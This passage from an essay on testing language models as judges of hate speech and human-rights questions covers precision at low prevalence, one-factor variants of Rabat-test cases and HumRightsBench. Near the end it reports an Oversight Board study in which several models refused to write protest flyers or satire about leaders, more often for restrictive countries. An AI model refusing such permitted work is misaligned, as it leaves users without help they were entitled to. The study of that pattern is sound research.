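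Xu and colleagues then tried two remedies. Training the classifier on vote shares instead of outcomes hardly changed the distance on split cases, and its F1 score on those cases fell to 0.46. Temperature scaling made all the classifier's probabilities less extreme, but did not make it better at recognising where judges disagree. The distance fell to 28 points on split cases but rose from 25 to 37 on unanimous ones. The test set contained only 112 split decisions. The study also did not test large language models, so current systems may behave differently.

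*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) found a similar trade-off in Arabic comments that annotators had checked for sexism. Training on divided labels brought models closer to the annotators on contested comments but further from them on unanimous ones. The models ranked contested comments only slightly higher than unanimous ones, and did hardly better than a simple method based on word frequencies.

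Large language models can also express doubt in words. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) gave models court opinions and dissents that three people had also annotated. When a model and an annotator disagreed, for most models it was most often because the annotator took a side and the model answered that it was hard to say. This caution can help identify close rulings only if a model shows it more often on questions that divide people.

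Vote counts also leave out disagreement about reasons. In *Vejdeland and Others v Sweden* (2012), about homophobic leaflets left in school lockers, several judges agreed with the result but criticised the majority's test as too vague or too restrictive of speech. A vote count would group them with the judges whose reasoning they rejected. In its immigration decision, the Oversight Board reported a majority and a minority but did not publish the numbers, so there is no vote share to use. A researcher can mark the case as divided and check whether a model identifies the arguments on both sides, but cannot say how confident the model should have been.

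## Whether results on decided cases carry over to other decisions

Few disputes about speech end in a ruling, and those that do are not typical. A model's score on decided cases is evidence of how it handles contested disputes whose facts someone has already established, but it does not show how the model would handle a moderator's daily queue.

### How disputes reach a ruling

Most posts reach the Oversight Board because someone appeals Meta's decision about them, although Meta can also refer cases itself. A hateful post that nobody reports is therefore unlikely to reach the Board, and so is a removal that the user accepts. In 2023 the Board issued about one decision for every 7,500 appeals. It chooses which appeals to decide instead of drawing them at random, so the ones it decides are not a representative sample.

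A speaker's complaint reaches the European Court of Human Rights by a different route. A state has to act against the speech, the speaker has to lose in the national courts, and the application has to meet the Court's admissibility rules. If prosecutors bring no charges or a national court acquits, the speaker usually has no complaint to bring to the Court. If the speech is extreme, the case may end at the admissibility stage, as *Belkacem v Belgium* did. Some of the remaining cases are still easy to decide, because a state that repeatedly convicts its critics for poor reasons produces a series of clear violations.

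Researchers can still use this material to compare two models or two prompts on disputes that divided competent people, and to find specific weaknesses, such as GPT-5.4's requirement of an individual assessment in *Tergek v Türkiye*. Such a weakness is likely to matter in similar disputes.

A model's success rate on decided cases does not carry over to ordinary posts. It may underestimate how well the model would do, because most posts are plainly harmless and a model that misreads the Knin cartoon may still sort them correctly. It may also overestimate how well the model would do, because the published facts of a decided case often identify the speaker and explain the setting and any allusions. A moderator may see only a line of slang, so a model that can judge the hardest cases may still misjudge ordinary posts.

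### The arithmetic of rarity

Even if a model's error rates stayed the same, its flags would be much less reliable on ordinary posts, because so few of those posts break the rules. Suppose a model catches 85 per cent of the posts that violate a rule (its recall) and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the posts that do not (its false-alarm rate). If *p* is the share of posts that violate the rule, the share of flags that are correct is

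precision = (0.85 × *p*) / (0.85 × *p* + 0.05 × (1 − *p*)).

About 94 per cent of the flags are correct when half the posts violate the rule, but only about 15 per cent are correct when 1 per cent of the posts violate it.

The real share on a large platform is lower still. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, took samples from all public tweets posted during 24 hours in September 2022. Three trained native speakers labelled each of 540,000 sampled tweets under Twitter's own policy. On average across eight languages, 0.29 per cent of tweets were hateful and 0.025 per cent were violent hate speech. That still amounted to about 225,000 hateful tweets a day in those languages. The table applies the invented model's error rates to each share.

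| Share of posts that violate the rule | Correct flags per 100,000 posts | Wrong flags per 100,000 posts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42,500 | 2,500 | 94% |
| 1% | 850 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 0.29% (hateful tweets) | 247 | 4,986 | 5% |
| 0.025% (violent hateful tweets) | 21 | 4,999 | 0.4% |

The model's false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.25 per cent, a twentieth of the assumed rate, for half of its flags to be correct at a prevalence of 0.29 per cent.

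The same calculation makes the results under German law look worse. Using von Cossel's logic tree, GPT-4o had a precision of 83 per cent and a false-alarm rate of just under 2 per cent on a set of posts of which roughly 9 per cent counted as punishable. If only 0.29 per cent of posts were punishable and its error rates stayed the same, its precision would fall to about 12 per cent.

Error rates from test sets would probably change on a platform. Test sets contain many provocative posts, while most posts on a platform are clearly not hateful, so the false-alarm rate should be lower there. False alarms were still a problem when Tonneau and colleagues tested systems on their representative sample. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 achieved high recall only with very low precision. The older classifiers, which give each tweet a score, could not combine high precision with high recall at any cut-off. Many of their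 false alarms were tweets that swore or insulted without attacking a protected group, and others quoted hatred or depended on context.

The prompt may have caused some of GPT-5.1's false alarms. It listed "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group as hate speech, whereas the annotators looked for direct attacks or the promotion of violence. The annotators agreed only moderately with each other, with a chance-corrected coefficient of 0.50. A newer model might do better with a prompt that matched the labels more closely.

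Precision also depends on where in the process a company uses the model. If users have already reported the posts and one in five breaks the rules, the invented model's precision is 81 per cent. A test on decided cases may therefore be a better guide to how a model performs on appeals than to how it performs when scanning everything people post.

### Changing one factor at a time

Agreement with a court's ruling cannot show whether a model weighed the Rabat factors, because in real cases several factors often point the same way. Fouad Belkacem led an organisation, called on viewers to fight non-Muslims and published his videos on YouTube. A model that reacted only to his violent words, or only to his position, would reach the same result as the Belgian courts. Even if each of the six factors could only be present or absent, there would be 64 combinations, far more than the 15 or 22 cases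 in the main tests.

A researcher can separate the factors by writing a case and changing one fact at a time. Suppose fighting broke out last week between the Varens, an invented ethnic minority, and other residents of their town. A popular town councillor writes on a public page with 20,000 followers: "Varens out of Mill Street by Sunday. You know what to do." Several people reply that they will come with bats. The model estimates the probability that the post meets the Rabat threshold for criminal incitement.

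| Factor | The one change | Expected effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The two groups have lived together peacefully for decades | Lower |
| Speaker | The writer is a resident with no office or following, posting on the same page | Lower |
| Intent | The councillor quotes someone else's post in order to condemn it | Much lower |
| Content and form | The post reads "I am tired of the Varens on Mill Street" | Lower |
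| Extent | The councillor sends the words to three friends, who give the same replies | Lower |
| Likelihood of harm | The replies mock the councillor, and nobody offers to come | Lower |
| None | The street has a different name | No change |

The researcher could also strengthen a factor. Making the speaker the commander of a local militia, for example, should raise the estimate. The change has to affect the speaker's influence over this audience, not their general fame.

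The factors overlap, so a careful test has to change one at a time and hold the others steady. A resident with no following is less likely to start a riot than a councillor, so the variant that changes the speaker keeps the same replies. The researcher should use several wordings of each change and start from a borderline case, since an extreme post may remain incitement after any single change. Asking the model for an estimate instead of a yes or no helps reveal small effects.

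The expected effects also depend on the legal question. If the councillor had been convicted and complained to the European Court of Human Rights, changes that made the post less dangerous should make a finding of "violation" more likely. If the question were whether Meta should remove the post, the likelihood of violence might matter less, because the Board ordered the removal of the Knin cartoon even though it did not expect imminent harm.

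Testing all 64 combinations would show how a model combines the factors. The Carter Center quotes UN guidance under which speech is a crime only if it meets all six criteria. A model that follows this guidance should not classify the post as criminal when any one factor is clearly missing, however strong the others are. If the model weighs the factors against each other, it could still classify a very explicit call for violence as criminal despite a small audience.

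Testing a model on variants of decided cases can show that it responds to a factor in the right direction, but not that it gives the factor the right weight. No court has ruled on the variants, so researchers would need lawyers to judge how large each effect should be.

### Studies that score parts of the judgment

No published study appears to score models on each of the Rabat factors. In the closest experiments, researchers vary some features of a post or ask a model several questions about it.

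Davidson (2025), in *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations*, gave models a hate speech policy and simulated posts that varied in their use of slurs, the user's demographic characteristics and other attributes. The larger models adjusted to context in ways that closely matched the judgments of 1,854 members of the public, though this does not show that they would agree with a court. Biases linked to demographic groups and particular words remained, especially in smaller models. Davidson also found, in *AI reasoning effort mirrors human decision time on content moderation tasks* (2025), that people took longer to decide and three leading models used more reasoning when important attributes did not vary.

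*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven moderation systems on artificial sentences and found that they often treated identical content differently. According to The Daily Pennsylvanian (2025), the researchers used more than 1.3 million sentences about 125 groups and combined every group and hateful phrase with weak incitement, strong incitement or a specific call to action. This design comes close to a one-factor test of content. The Annenberg School for Communication, where both researchers work, reported that they were still studying the effect of incitement and calls to action. But such artificial sentences leave out most of what the Rabat test considers, such as the speaker's standing and recent events.

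Other researchers split hate speech into separate questions. *xList-Hate* (2026) has a model answer ten questions about a post, including whether it dehumanises a group, wishes harm on it or encourages violence, and combines the answers in a way people can inspect. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses ten survey items, including ones on insult, humiliation and support for genocide, but none on the speaker's influence or how far the comment spread. *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech* (2022) considers the speaker's influence, the audience's grievances and the means of spreading the message. However, it applies a single label, "dangerous", only when all its criteria are met, so a model's score on that label cannot show which criterion the model misjudged.

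Jradi, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2026) had language models rate ten attributes of hate speech and found that some ratings agreed with people's while others ran in the opposite direction. A statistical model that combined the ratings still explained up to 71 per cent of the variation in the human scores, more than direct questions did. Separate scores for each factor matter because a statistical model can correct a backward rating by giving it a negative weight, so the overall score can be good even when the language model rates a factor backwards.

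### HumRightsBench and scenarios written by experts

Researchers can avoid the selection effects in decided cases by writing their own cases. Thais, Kennedy and colleagues did this for HumRightsBench, a test of reasoning about international human rights law (*Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs*, 2026). The pilot covers only the right to water. One scenario describes an informal settlement where the public taps are often dry and unsafe water from private wells costs several days' wages. The model has to identify the type of failure, choose the applicable legal rule, rank several rules by authority and relevance, and propose remedies.

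In May 2026, Gemini 3 had an overall accuracy of 0.577, GPT-5 of 0.537 and Claude Opus 4.7 of 0.508. Qwen 3.5-9B, a much smaller open model, scored 0.339. The models were best at choosing the rule, where Claude reached 0.774, and worst at ranking rules, where none scored above 0.24. The ranking task had a strict pass mark and depended largely on placing binding treaties above non-binding guidance. Thais and colleagues accept that the task hardly tests how a model applies law to facts.

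The scores for remedies are even harder to interpret. Two people rated 40 of the models' answers, and their agreement on which ones passed was barely above chance (kappa 0.02). Thais and colleagues used those ratings to set the pass mark for an automatic measure of similarity to reference answers. The measure agreed only weakly with ratings held back from this process (kappa 0.12). The overall accuracies include these remedy scores.

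A written scenario can describe an everyday problem that no court would hear, and it has no published ruling that a model could have memorised. But its reference answer depends entirely on the people who write and check it. Thais and colleagues wanted three expert ratings for each scenario, but three scenarios received none because reviewers dropped out. The reviewers who responded generally found the scenarios realistic but approved only 63 per cent of the ranking questions.

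The results tell us little about hate speech, because the scenarios mostly concern what a state must provide or prevent, not when it may punish speech. The method would suit speech cases, though. Thais and colleagues designed the scenarios so that they could change the place, the affected group or the institution and check whether the model's reasoning stayed stable. A version for speech could vary the Rabat factors in the same way. Thais and colleagues also plan to ask models to identify the right legal test from the facts.

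### Judging speech and helping people speak

A model that judges other people's speech well may still refuse to help users write their own. The Oversight Board's July 2026 study of political criticism measured how often models refuse. It used requests, made in March 2026, for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of them (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) enforce laws against criticising those in power. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

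On average, the ten models refused 14 per cent of requests about the permissive places and 34 per cent of those about the restrictive ones, but there were large differences between models. The requests came from Australia, so the user was not in any of the countries concerned.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
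| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

The Board could not determine the cause. Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate even though it protects political speech, which suggests that laws against criticism are not the whole explanation. When the Board instead asked the models for opinions on leaders, they refused 41 per cent of the time for both groups of places.

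These figures do not show how well the models would judge a case. Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a flyer about the King of Thailand and mentioned Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy. It might still correctly answer that punishing someone for such a flyer would violate Article 19 of the Covenant, but the Board did not ask it that. A high score on decided cases also does not predict what a model will write, because its developer may train it to avoid certain topics or to protect users from risk.

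Researchers could ask a model whether a state may punish someone for handing out a particular flyer, and in a separate conversation ask it to write a flyer with the same message. If the model called the punishment unjustified but refused to write the flyer, a lack of legal knowledge would not explain the refusal.

### Agreement and authority

A model that matched every ruling of the European Court for ten years would still have no authority to decide the next complaint. The Court's authority comes from a treaty that states have ratified, and the Oversight Board's decisions on individual posts bind Meta because Meta agreed to follow them. Both bodies also draw standing from taking submissions from those involved and publishing reasons under their own names.

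These tests use rulings as reference answers because people with authority made them. If a model replaced those people, there would be no new rulings to check it against, and no one could use such a test to tell whether it had begun to go wrong. Courts also sometimes need to change their approach, and a model that reproduced past outcomes would continue to follow the old one.

This argument may have little bearing on the millions of posts that no judge will ever see. Platforms already use automated systems on them, so the realistic alternative to a language model is often an older classifier or a hurried moderator. That is a good reason to compare their error rates, but the comparison needs to use ordinary posts. Users also have an interest in predictable decisions, and the disagreements between systems that Fasching and Lelkes found mean that whether a post stays up could depend on which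 system the platform bought.

A model may still help people who have the authority to decide. Tonneau and colleagues found that classifiers too inaccurate to remove tweets on their own could rank them usefully. About half of all hateful tweets were among the 3.2 per cent with the highest scores. At the average rate of hate speech, about one in 22 of these high-scoring tweets would be hateful, compared with one in 345 of all tweets.

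They then simulated a system in which three people reviewed each high-ranking tweet. With the number of moderators Twitter had reported, the system would have prevented about a quarter of users' engagement with hateful tweets. Preventing 80 per cent of this engagement in English would have cost about 1.3 per cent of the company's annual revenue. The simulation used older classifiers because GPT-5.1 gave only yes-or-no answers, so the results do not show how well a language model would rank the tweets.

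A system that assists in this way still partly determines the result, because a tweet that falls below the cut-off stays online without anyone reviewing it. The effect differs between languages. At the reported staffing levels, Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese tweets would have gone almost unmoderated. A platform could check the effect by having people review a random sample of low-ranking posts.

Reviewers may also defer to a model's recommendation, especially when it comes with fluent reasons. The tests on decided cases score the model alone, so they cannot show whether people decide better with its help. To find out, researchers would have to give similar cases to two groups of reviewers, show only one group the model's analysis, and compare their decisions.
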